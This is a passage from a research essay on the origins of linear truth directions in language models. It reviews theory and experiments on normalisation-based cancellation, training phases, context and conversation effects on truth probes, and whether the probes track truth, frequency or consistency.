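This improves the model's own predictions, even without a probe. At the second subject x′, where the model predicts y′, attention averages over the three tokens x, y and x′, so the activation contains a third of each token's contribution. If the first statement is false, the leftover terms make the activation longer. Normalisation then shrinks all of its components, which lowers the score of the correct attribute g(x′).

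Theorem 1 compares this score with the highest score of any other token. Let L be the length of the activation before normalisation. If W has the blocks described above and the position vectors favour attributes at this point, the gap is

min(β₁, β₂) / 3L after a true statement, and 0 after a false one

The proof assumes that the two subjects differ and that the first attribute in the text is not also correct for the second subject. After a false statement, nothing cancels the score of the first subject's correct attribute, so it ties with the score of the second subject's correct attribute and the gap is zero.

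For example, suppose that the first subject is "the capital of France" and the second is "Churchill's nationality". With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, all four coefficients at 3, and no position contributions, the model's predictions are as follows:

| First attribute | Probability of "British" | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of each other token except "Rome" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris (true) | 94% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
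| Rome (false) | 35% | 35% | 0.84% |
| Rome (false), divided by the same length as the true case | 49% | 49% | 0.08% |

As the last row shows, normalisation raises the probability of tokens other than "British" and "Paris" to more than five times its level after a true statement. This lowers the model's loss on false texts, where the second attribute is random and so is usually one of those other tokens. Without the extra shrinkage, the model would still split its confidence between "British" and "Paris", but it would give the other tokens even less probability than after a true statement.

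The prediction is still far from ideal. After a false statement, the best possible model would give each of the 20 attributes a probability of 5%. This one still gives higher probabilities to "British" and to "Paris", which has nothing to do with Churchill. Ravfogel and colleagues observed the same two peaks in the trained model.

### Why gradient descent produces the blocks

Theorems 1 and 2 assume the structure of W. Theorem 3 shows how training can produce it, for an even simpler model without position vectors. Training starts from W = 0 and takes two gradient steps on the loss for predicting y from x, then one on the loss for predicting y′ from x, y and x′. Each step has size N/ρ. The resulting W has all the terms in the table of contributions, with the right signs, plus errors of order 1/N in each entry.

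In the first step, all tokens have the same score. The gradient raises the score of the attribute that most often follows each subject, so W maps e_x to u_g(x). False texts have little effect because their attributes are spread evenly over all N possibilities.

By the second step, the activation over x is e_x + u_g(x), with length √2. Since normalisation fixes the total length, the model can raise the score of g(x) in two ways: by adding to that slot or by removing something from another one. The gradient does both in equal measure and adds

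0.35 × (u_g(x) − e_x)

The subject's negative term −α₁e_x comes from this step. Without normalisation, it would not arise here, because the input slot would not affect the prediction.

The third step works on the second subject, x′. The activation there still contains a third of what x contributed, which is −0.12e_x + 0.45u_g(x). These leftovers are no use for predicting y′, and they make the activation longer, which reduces the score of g(x′). In true texts, y always appears together with x. The gradient can therefore remove some of the leftovers by giving y the opposite contribution, roughly

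0.01e_s − 0.05u_y

In the trained matrix, −β₂u_y appeared before α₂e_s, which fits its being nearly four times as large here.

After these three steps, the cancellation is still slight. The squared length of the summed contributions is only about 7% smaller for a true pair than for a false one, and training has to continue for the difference to become large. Ravfogel and colleagues also chose the order of the steps by hand, whereas ordinary training reduces all the losses at once. The theorem therefore shows that gradients push W towards the right structure, and the experiments show that training continues in that direction.

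False texts contribute almost nothing to any of the three steps. In this model, the truth direction is a by-product of removing the first statement's leftovers, and it should appear even if every statement in the training data is true. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is about a different incentive, the benefit of recognising that a text is unreliable. Which incentive matters depends on whether the model has an easier way to remove the leftovers.

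### Two phases in a fully trained model

In the main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues again used a model with one attention layer and trained all of it, including the token vectors and the attention weights. With 512 subjects and 512 attributes but only 256 numbers in each activation, the tokens could no longer have separate slots. They trained the model on 50,000 batches of 128 texts, with 99% of the texts true. During training, they fitted linear probes to the activations, using equal numbers of true and false texts, and averaged the results over five random starting points.

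The model first memorised the facts. Within about 1,000 batches, it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 in both true and false texts. By then it had seen each subject about 500 times, but only about 1,300 false texts in total.

A linear encoding of truth appeared much later, and abruptly, after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million texts. At about the same time, the model stopped assigning high probability to the correct attribute after a false statement. The encoding probably caused this change, although the timing alone does not prove it.

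The long delay makes sense given how the two skills reduce the loss. Memorising a fact helps with nearly every text that mentions it. The model cannot recognise a false statement until it knows the correct attribute, and doing so helps mostly with the 1% of texts that are false.

The encoding is not perfect, and it depends on the size of the model. The AUROC of the probes at the second subject, at the end of training, was as follows:

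| Number of subjects | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

When activations had 32 dimensions, the probes did no better than chance. With larger activations, performance fell as the number of facts grew, but the probes could still read truth even when there were many more facts than dimensions.

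#### Does the same mechanism operate?

The best evidence that the trained model uses the same mechanism is that a probe could separate true from false only after normalisation, as Theorem 2 predicts. Probes on the token vectors, and on the activation after attention but before normalisation, did no better than guessing. The attention weights had also come close to averaging the first subject and its attribute, as in the simplified model.

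The token vectors had changed too. Along their main direction of variation, a subject's vector was roughly the negative of its correct attribute's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues found a neat version of this when they kept attention uniform and started training from one-hot vectors. The token vectors became approximately

subject x: e_x − e_g(x)

attribute y: e_y − e_s

For a true pair, the two vectors are exact opposites, so their sum is zero and remains zero after W is applied. For a false pair, the learned W gives a sum with a squared length of 12. The model therefore stores part of its knowledge in the token vectors instead of in W, but cancellation still distinguishes true pairs from false ones.

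Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible solution. When they trained the token vectors, the results varied considerably between runs, and some settings did not produce the expected pattern. The pattern in W was much clearer when they froze random token vectors and used only 32 subjects with 512 dimensions. Random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, which is close to what the theory assumes.

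In the simplified model, false texts should vary more than true ones before normalisation, because they contain the same terms plus the leftovers. Ravfogel and colleagues report that true texts varied more in a plot of the first two principal components, yet they describe this as what the simplified model predicts. The trained model may combine cancellation with something the theory leaves out.

### The effect of depth

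In the simplified model, attention is uniform at every position, so truth should be readable at the first attribute as well as at the second subject. In the trained one-layer model, the AUROC at the first attribute was only between 0.49 and 0.62. Computing truth there would not improve the model's predictions, because truth is useful only for predicting the second attribute, and a single layer cannot pass the result to the position where that prediction is made.

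Models with more layers can use another strategy. In four of five runs with three layers, the first layer compared the subject and the attribute at the attribute's position, and the second layer copied the result to the second subject. Some models with several layers instead made the comparison at the second subject, as the one-layer model does.

The copying strategy is closer to what researchers observe in language models, where they usually read truth from the end of a statement. A one-layer model can show how a comparison becomes linear, but explaining why the result is available before the next statement begins requires at least two layers.

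### Why the results differ when every text is true

Linear separation appeared in the fully trained model at every truth rate below 1 that the researchers tried, from 0.5 to 0.999. Higher rates delayed it, presumably because false texts were rarer. The theory does not predict the length of the delay.

With ρ = 1, the training data contains no false texts. The simplified version of the model still learns to separate true from false statements and makes sharper predictions after true ones, but the fully trained version does not learn the separation.

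The difference comes from attention. When every text is true, the first statement contains no useful information about the second attribute, and whatever the model copies from it interferes with the prediction. The simplified model must give two thirds of its attention to the first subject and its attribute, so it can remove this interference only by making the copied terms cancel. A model that can change its attention has an easier option: it can attend only to the second subject. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the trained model quickly does this. The activation at the second subject then contains no information about the first statement, including whether it is true.

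They also calculate the first gradient step on the attention weights, for a model that has already learned W. If β is the strength of the associative memory, the push on each token's attention is approximately proportional to

−β/2 for x, 0 for y, and β/2 for x′

so attention moves to the second subject. However, the calculation assumes that the model splits its prediction evenly between the correct attributes of the two subjects. This is right before the attribute has learned to cancel the first subject's contribution, but not afterwards. Once the cancellation is complete, the push still favours x′ but becomes much weaker, because there is little left to remove. The calculation therefore explains the result at ρ = 1 best if attention shifts before the cancellation has formed.

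Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain why truth encoding appears when ρ is below 1. A plausible reason is that a model attending only to the second subject is confidently wrong about nearly all false texts, so it can reduce its loss by attending to the first statement too. This would also explain why the encoding takes longer to appear when false texts are rare.

If that is right, the truth co-occurrence hypothesis matters more for the fully trained model than Theorem 3 suggests. But comparing ρ = 1 with lower rates does not isolate the effect of co-occurrence, because lowering ρ both introduces false statements and makes them cluster. A better control would keep 1% of statements false but make the truth of the second statement independent of the truth of the first. The first statement would then not help predict the second, and a model with trainable attention should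 again learn to ignore it.

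## Tests in larger transformers and the effect of context

The synthetic texts contain only invented tokens, and the models trained on them have no feed-forward networks. To get closer to real language models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on English sentences. They then looked for the same behaviour in two pretrained models.

### Training on English sentences

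The sentences came from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts grouped by relation, such as the language a person speaks or the place where someone was born. Ravfogel and colleagues made a false version of each fact by substituting another attribute from the same relation, such as a wrong language for the right one. Each training text joined two randomly chosen statements that were either both true or both false, and 99% of the texts were true. The models had two, five or nine layers. Each layer had two attention heads and a feed-forward network, and the activations were vectors of 256 numbers.

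Training went through the same two phases as on the synthetic texts. Memorisation came first, followed by a linear encoding of truth and lower confidence in false texts. By the end, a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. Memorisation took about the same time in all runs, but the speed of the later drop in confidence varied much more.

So neither feed-forward networks nor real vocabulary prevents the encoding from forming. The experiment doesn't show that real text gives models the same incentive to form it, because the researchers built that incentive into the data by giving both statements in a text the same truth value. If the wrong attributes were chosen uniformly, models could also use a shortcut that Marks and Tegmark removed from their city statements, because a rare attribute would suggest that a statement is false.

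Each model also learned only one relation, so the experiment can't show whether a direction learned from languages would work on birthplaces. Ravfogel and colleagues leave that question to future work. The gap is significant because the one-layer theory predicts that transfer should succeed. Without a transfer test, we can't rule out that the direction only detects mismatched names and languages.

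### False sentences before a prompt

Llama 3 8B was trained on ordinary text, in which nobody controlled how true and false statements occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues gave it CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak, with the last word removed, and put true or false sentences of the same kind before them. They measured the probability of the first token of the correct answer, using 128 sets of preceding sentences for each condition.

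The negative log-probability of the correct answer was 1.52 higher after two false sentences than after two true ones, so the answer was about 4.55 times less likely. For example, a probability of 50% after two true sentences would correspond to 11% after two false ones.

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts this drop, but there is a simpler explanation. The preceding sentences have the same form as the test sentence, so they work like examples in a prompt. After two sentences that pair a person with the wrong language, a model could predict another wrong pairing without representing truth in general. A better test would put false sentences about chemistry before a sentence about languages.

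To test whether the truth direction contributes to the effect of the context, Ravfogel and colleagues also steered the model. They added three times the mass-mean direction at layer 11, where their classifier worked best, to the activation of every token. The correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences, so steering partly reversed this effect.

Adding the vector once would already move the average false statement to the average true one, so this is a large shift. A comparison with random directions, like the one Li and colleagues made, would help rule out a general effect of large shifts. The shift also applies to the test sentence, so it may strengthen the model's recall of the fact instead of changing how the model treats the false sentences. Steering only the earlier sentences would separate these possibilities.

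### Checkpoints from the training of Pythia

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on web text, using checkpoints that EleutherAI released from many points in its training. They joined four CounterFact statements, of which the first three were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how much its uncertainty (the entropy of its next-token distribution) rose after a false context. They also trained a probe to tell whether the context was true.

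| Training step | Correct completions | Extra entropy after false context | Probe AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases here, because the entropy gap keeps widening late in training, when memorisation has nearly levelled off. I would give this pattern little weight.

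At step 3,000, the entropy gap had reached 42% of its final size, while memorisation had reached only 28%. The two rise together for most of training. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps introducing new facts, which is plausible, since the model could learn to recognise falsehoods about familiar facts while still memorising others. The probe results seem noisy, because the untrained model's AUROC was 0.38 when it should be close to 0.5.

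In the one-layer model, normalisation creates the linear separation. There was no sign of this in Pythia, where truth became readable gradually over many layers. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, and expect large models to use others too.

Training looked less orderly when *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested models on misconceptions and surprising truths. The answers of the OLMo 3 and Apertus models swung during training even while their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. The paper attributes the swings to competition for limited capacity between general mechanisms and shallow ones that form early. These tests measure the models' answers, so they don't show whether a truth direction in the activations also fluctuates.

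### How premises move a probe

In ordinary text, neighbouring statements often bear on one another. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how the probability that a probe gives to a statement changes when premises come before it. They call this change the premise effect:

premise effect = p(statement after premises) − p(statement alone)

Some of the prompts describe a picture that the model can't see. For example, a prompt may contain the description "Four children are playing in some water", a label marking it correct or incorrect, and then the statement "The children are wet". Other prompts contain a school science question, some general facts that bear on it, and a right or wrong answer.

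The table shows average probabilities from logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B. The probes' training data contained no premises. The average probability without premises was 0.50 in both datasets.

| Premises | Science, supported answer | Science, contradicted answer | Picture, supported statement | Picture, contradicted statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
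| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Context therefore moves a statement's representation along a fixed direction, mostly the right way when the prompt labels the premises correct. But labeling a picture's description incorrect made almost no difference, although it should remove the description's support for the statement. For the science questions, the model might rely on information from training that the premises are true, but it has no such information about the pictures. With the pictures, the probe seems to respond to whether the premise and the statement match, much as the polarity-dependent direction responds to whether a city and a country match.

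Irrelevant text also changed the probe's probabilities. In the science questions, unrelated premises changed the probability by about 0.9 times as much as relevant ones, and random characters by 1.04 times as much. These ratios measure only the size of the change, so irrelevant text may have raised the probability for some statements and lowered it for others. Training the probe on prompts with premises reduced the ratios to 0.58 for unrelated premises and 0.52 for random characters.

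The later layers of the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B responded more strongly than those of the base version to whether the prompt called a premise correct. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

They also intervened on the premises alone. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations at the end of premises that the prompt called correct towards "false". When they then measured the next statement along the same direction, the probability of supported statements had dropped by up to about ten percentage points, and that of contradicted statements had risen. The position of one statement along the direction therefore affects the position of the next. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis requires such a link between unrelated statements,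 but these premises bore directly on the statements that followed.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked whether context changes the truth direction. They told four chat models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false completion from the activation before the true one. They measured the angle between the differences obtained with and without the passage. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle ones. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

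However, the truth labels cancel out of this measurement. For a true statement, the difference is "support" minus "refute", and for a false one it is "refute" minus "support". Reversing both differences leaves the angle between them unchanged. The result therefore describes how context changes the way a model prepares to argue for or against a claim, which may differ from how it represents truth.

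### Conversations that invert the probe

Longer contexts can reverse how a probe classifies an answer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model. They asked it yes-or-no questions, supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

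To summarise the results, they computed a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

Here φ⁺ is the probe's score (w · x + b) for the factual answer and φ⁻ is its score for the other answer. If, for the question about sound, the probe gives 3 to "No" and −2 to "Yes", that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe scores false answers above true ones overall.

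#### Opposite day

A very short prompt made the margin negative. It consisted of an announcement that today was opposite day, an instruction to give the opposite of each real answer, and two examples of wrong answers. The separation between factual and non-factual answers shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern.

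The probe may have learned which answer the situation called for, which is normally also the factual one. Jayabahu (2026) notes more generally in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a probe fitted only where truth and the expected answer coincide can't show which of the two it tracks. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained their probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that its direction had to separate factual answers from non-factual ones in both cases. They used this new probe for the conversations below.

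#### Consciousness and chakras

They replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the share that were factual, counting a denial of conscious experience as factual:

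| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The inversion also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it doesn't depend on replaying another model's words. It appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality. The inversion was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

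Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin for questions about its subject. A story about a language model, also called Gemma, that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more.

The conversation could also change the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activation just before the answer, and steering along it normally pushed Gemma towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering moved its answers to questions about chakras towards "No", but it kept its usual effect after the consciousness conversation.

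These experiments cover only a few conversations. The main probe also reads the activation over an answer the researchers supplied, so its results do not show that the direction determines what Gemma generates. The steering experiment uses a different position and direction, so it does not show this either.

### A property of the text or a role?

Under the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, the direction in these inversions could encode a property that the model infers about the current text. This property would have to be specific, for example that the text presents claims about chakras as true. In the hypothesis's simplest form, all statements in a text share one truth value, so false claims about chakras should also affect general facts, but the margin for those barely moved. Inferring that the text contains random errors would not explain a negative margin either. Random answers to yes-or-no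 questions are right half the time, so the margin should only shrink towards zero.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the model is playing a role, and that its activations reflect what a speaker in that role would assert. In a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In another test, adding an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the margin for chakras questions back towards the factual side, though not above zero. The weak effect of stories also fits this interpretation, since telling a story about a believer is different from speaking as one.

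All three observations are also compatible with the model inferring a property of a speaker or a passage instead of the whole text. Two speakers can differ in reliability, and a clearly fictional text provides little evidence about the answer to a question asked after it. The personas that Joshi and colleagues propose are such properties, so the two readings overlap.

Some evidence suggests that role-playing alone does not change a truth probe's scores very much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested it on falsehoods the person would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an "aether". On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Fine-tuning the model on in-character answers made it identify as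 the person 98% of the time but raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05. With a system prompt alone, the model identified as the person 100% of the time, and the probe's scores also changed little.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to bad behaviour more widely. Only 6% of this model's answers were misaligned, but its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The two experiments used different statements, but the contrast suggests that a model's in-character answers and the position of its activations along the truth direction can change separately.

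The role did have some effect. With all four methods of inducing a persona, the probe's scores for falsehoods that the person would have believed rose relative to its scores for falsehoods that the person would have rejected. The much larger shifts in Gemma could be due to the different model and probe. They could also arise because the chakras conversation is full of claims about the subject of the test questions, whereas a system prompt only describes a character. That explanation would support the view that the probe tracks an inferred property of the text. However, fine-tuning on in-character answers probably exposed the model to some of the person's false beliefs, and it still changed the probe's scores very little.

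Experiments that vary the speaker, the role and the false claims separately would distinguish the two readings better:

| Context before the test questions | Prediction if the direction encodes a property of the text | Prediction if it follows the model's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else makes false claims, and the model has no part in the conversation | The margin falls on that topic | The margin hardly changes |
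| The model speaks in character but makes no false claims | The margin hardly changes | The margin falls for claims that the character would dispute |
| A text with no consistent character makes false claims on many topics | The margin also falls on topics that the text does not mention | The margin hardly changes |

The system prompts that Sturgeon and colleagues used come close to the second of these contexts, and their results count against the role reading. The stories do not provide the first context, because the model still tells them and they are openly fictional. A closer match would have the user paste in the chakras conversation as a transcript of two other speakers and then ask Gemma the same questions.

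## Does the direction track truth, frequency or consistency?

Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model learns a direction that separates correct attributes from random ones. In their artificial data, the correct attribute is also the most frequent one for its subject and the only one that follows a fixed rule. The direction could therefore track truth, frequency or consistency, and training a probe on that model cannot distinguish between them. Separating the three requires changing how the errors arise.

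### Two rules, one of them false

Suppose that false texts no longer contain random attributes. Instead, they follow a second fixed rule, h, which gives every subject a wrong attribute:

| Subject | Correct rule g | False rule h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of France | Paris | Rome |
| Capital of Italy | Rome | Tokyo |
| Capital of Japan | Tokyo | Paris |

As before, both attributes in a text follow g with probability ρ. Otherwise, both now follow h. With N subjects, the probability of a text is

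P(x, y, x′, y′) = ρ/N² if both attributes follow g, (1 − ρ)/N² if both follow h, and 0 otherwise

Swapping g with h and ρ with 1 − ρ leaves all of these probabilities unchanged. When ρ is 0.5, swapping g and h alone is enough. The training data then has the same distribution whichever rule is correct, so nothing a model learns from it can depend on which one is. For other values of ρ, one rule is more common, but it need not be the correct one.

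At ρ = 0.5, recognising which rule the first attribute follows still reduces the model's loss on the second by one bit, as it did with random errors, so a direction that separates the two rules may develop. A probe trained on human labels would then find it. But someone who believed h could give the same texts the opposite labels, find the same direction with the opposite sign, and have equally good evidence for calling it a truth direction.

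The cancellation mechanism from the one-layer model, which relies on correct pairs having shorter sums than mismatched ones, has the same problem. With two rules, a natural guess is that each token contributes a weighted average of what it would contribute under each rule alone, with weights ρ and 1 − ρ. If all the coefficients are 1, the squared length of the sum is 4(1 − ρ)² for an attribute that follows g, 4ρ² for one that follows h, and 2 + 2[ρ² + (1 − ρ)²] for one that follows neither:

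| Share of texts that follow the correct rule | Correct attribute | Attribute from the false rule | Any other attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 3.36 |

When 80% of texts are correct, the correct attributes have the shortest sums. When only 20% are correct, the attributes from the false rule have the shortest sums, so the direction is reversed. At 50%, the mechanism can't distinguish the two rules and separates only familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones. This analysis only extends the simplified model, and a transformer with more layers could also learn a separate direction that represents which rule a text follows.

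Real falsehoods rarely form such a complete alternative to the truth. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that facts also constrain one another. For example, if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. A writer who says Rome is the capital of France also has to explain where the French parliament meets. If a false claim leads to contradictions, they could count against it however often people repeat it. But contradictions are evidence of inconsistency, so they would not expose a false account that avoids them, such as a carefully planned fictional world.

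### Training on right and wrong mathematics

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on mathematics to compare random errors with a consistent false rule. The main datasets contain 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution to 3(2x + 5) − 4x ends in 2x + 15. In one condition, the wrong solution contains a random slip and might end in 2x + 11. In the other, every wrong solution to a problem of this type applies the same false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

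A common way to score such a model is to check whether it finds the correct solution more probable than one wrong solution. This is misleading when errors are random. If the correct solution has a probability of 0.5 and ten wrong ones have 0.05 each, the correct one wins every comparison, even though the model gives right and wrong answers the same total probability. Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong solution that the error generator could produce and computes

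share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, however many forms the errors take. The results were as follows:

| Parameters | Random errors, pairs won | Random errors, correct share | One false rule, correct share | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
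| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Only the largest of these models favours correct solutions over random errors, and by much less than the pairwise comparison suggests. A second dataset with a different generator gave almost the same share at that size, 59.4%. The low shares in the smaller models probably don't reflect a preference for errors, because small models spread probability over answers they have never seen. When Krestnikov trained models on related arithmetic with no wrong solutions, the smallest gave correct answers only 64.1% of the probability, while the 86-million-parameter model gave them 99.7%.

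No model favours the correct solutions when the false ones follow a consistent rule. The argument about g and h predicts this result for two equally common rules. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probability.

The model then assigns a higher probability to the more frequent of the two. When 40% of the solutions were correct and 60% followed the false rule, the model rated the false solution more probable in 72% of pairs. When only 20% were correct, this rose to 90%. Random errors had much less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that reproduced frequencies would give the correct one a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

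Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs assigned a higher probability to the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Consistent errors can therefore be about as probable to a model as the truth in ordinary prose too, although this comparison did not control for length.

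#### What Krestnikov withdrew

In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws three earlier claims: that models favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe, that they do worse than chance when errors are consistent, and that they prefer correct answers at every model size. The main evidence for the first claim was that replacing one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer from 47% to 79%. But the correct answer's share of the probability hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%), so the pair score rose only because the probability of errors was split between two answers. Despite the paper's title, Krestnikov now presents compression only as an interpretation of the results.

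A second experiment also failed to support the compression idea, but it produced an exception to the main finding, because the models did not adopt a consistent false rule as easily as the true one. The false rule adds a number to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and leaves the remaining steps correct. In the simplest version the number is always the same, yet the correct share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest. Perhaps the correct answer has an advantage because the false rule requires computing the correct product first. However, rules with up to 64 different numbers to memorise did not raise the share further, and Krestnikov has not tested an explanation.

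#### Errors that the model can predict

The most informative experiment keeps the list of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17.5 per problem, and varies how the training data chooses among them. The table shows the correct share in a model with 474 million parameters, on problems that were not in its training data:

| How the data chooses the wrong answer | Correct share |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 54.9% |
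| By a calculation that the model does not learn | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three digits in the problem | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The calculation in the second row is as deterministic as the one in the last, but it gives the errors no advantage because the model fails to learn it. The advantage therefore seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error, rather than on whether the error follows a rule. The pattern held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

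Even at a share of 43.4%, the correct answer is more probable than the wrong answer that the false rule selects. When only those two are compared, the correct answer has about 64% of the probability. Together, these figures imply that the correct answer gets roughly 43%, the selected wrong answer 24%, and all the other wrong answers 33%. The result may just reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic. Krestnikov can't rule this out, because the two conditions used different problems and the saved results contain only ratios.

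These experiments measure outputs, and Krestnikov did not look for directions in the activations. A model could represent perfectly which rule a solution follows and still score 50%, because the problem alone does not indicate whether a right or a wrong solution comes next. The results show that next-token prediction does not generally favour truth over a consistent alternative. To find out what a truth direction tracks, researchers could train models on texts that each follow g or h throughout, vary how common each rule is, and fit probes.

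### What is true and what sounds true

Outside artificial data, the main alternative explanation is that the direction tracks plausibility rather than truth. A claim can sound true because its words often appear together, or because it resembles other true claims. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* includes a test of surprising truths and misconceptions. One prompt in it labels "Crocodiles are reptiles" as true and then requires a label for "Frogs are reptiles".

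As described earlier, models swing during pretraining between answering with what is true and answering with what sounds true. One extra training step barely changed the answers, which suggests that each state lasts for a while. However, the largest swing in the paper, from 81% to 0% and back to 82%, comes from an arithmetic test, not the test of truth.

Some of the swings may also have a simpler explanation. The test has one set of 287 surprising truths and another of 277 common misconceptions. If the correct answer is "True" throughout the first set and "False" throughout the second, a general drift towards answering "True" would raise accuracy on the first and lower it on the second, without any change in how the model represents truth. Mixing surprising truths with surprising falsehoods in one set would control for this.

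If the swings are real, a truth direction found at one checkpoint may not influence the model's answers at the next, and training on more text may not stop the model from relying on plausibility. Probing for both truth and plausibility at every checkpoint would show whether the activations change too, or only the answers.

### Statements that do not resemble training text

Frequency could also matter if a model separates true from false statements only when they look like text it has seen. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, researchers at Meta and the University of Zurich tested this by adding typos or stray punctuation to statements, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model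 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For OLMo, whose training data is public, perplexity was closely related to how often the statements' phrases appeared in that data.

They trained new probes on the altered statements, whereas most transfer experiments only test old probes. This difference is important because an old probe can fail even when truth is still readable along another direction. If a new probe also fails, the activations themselves probably separate true from false less well.

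On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the changes. Performance fell as perplexity rose, at about the same rate for linear and non-linear probes. It fell even faster when the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was true. The decline appeared in most of the ten models but varied greatly, and it was steepest in the largest, Llama 3.1 70B. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the decline was no smaller when the test included only questions the model answered correctly.

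Part of this decline may be trivial, since enough typos can make a city's name unrecognisable to anyone. But the decline also fits the idea that a truth direction depends on an associative memory. To judge "Paris is in France", the model has to recognise "Paris" and retrieve what it has stored about the city. If an unusual spelling prevents this, the model has nothing to compare with "France", however common the fact is in the training text.

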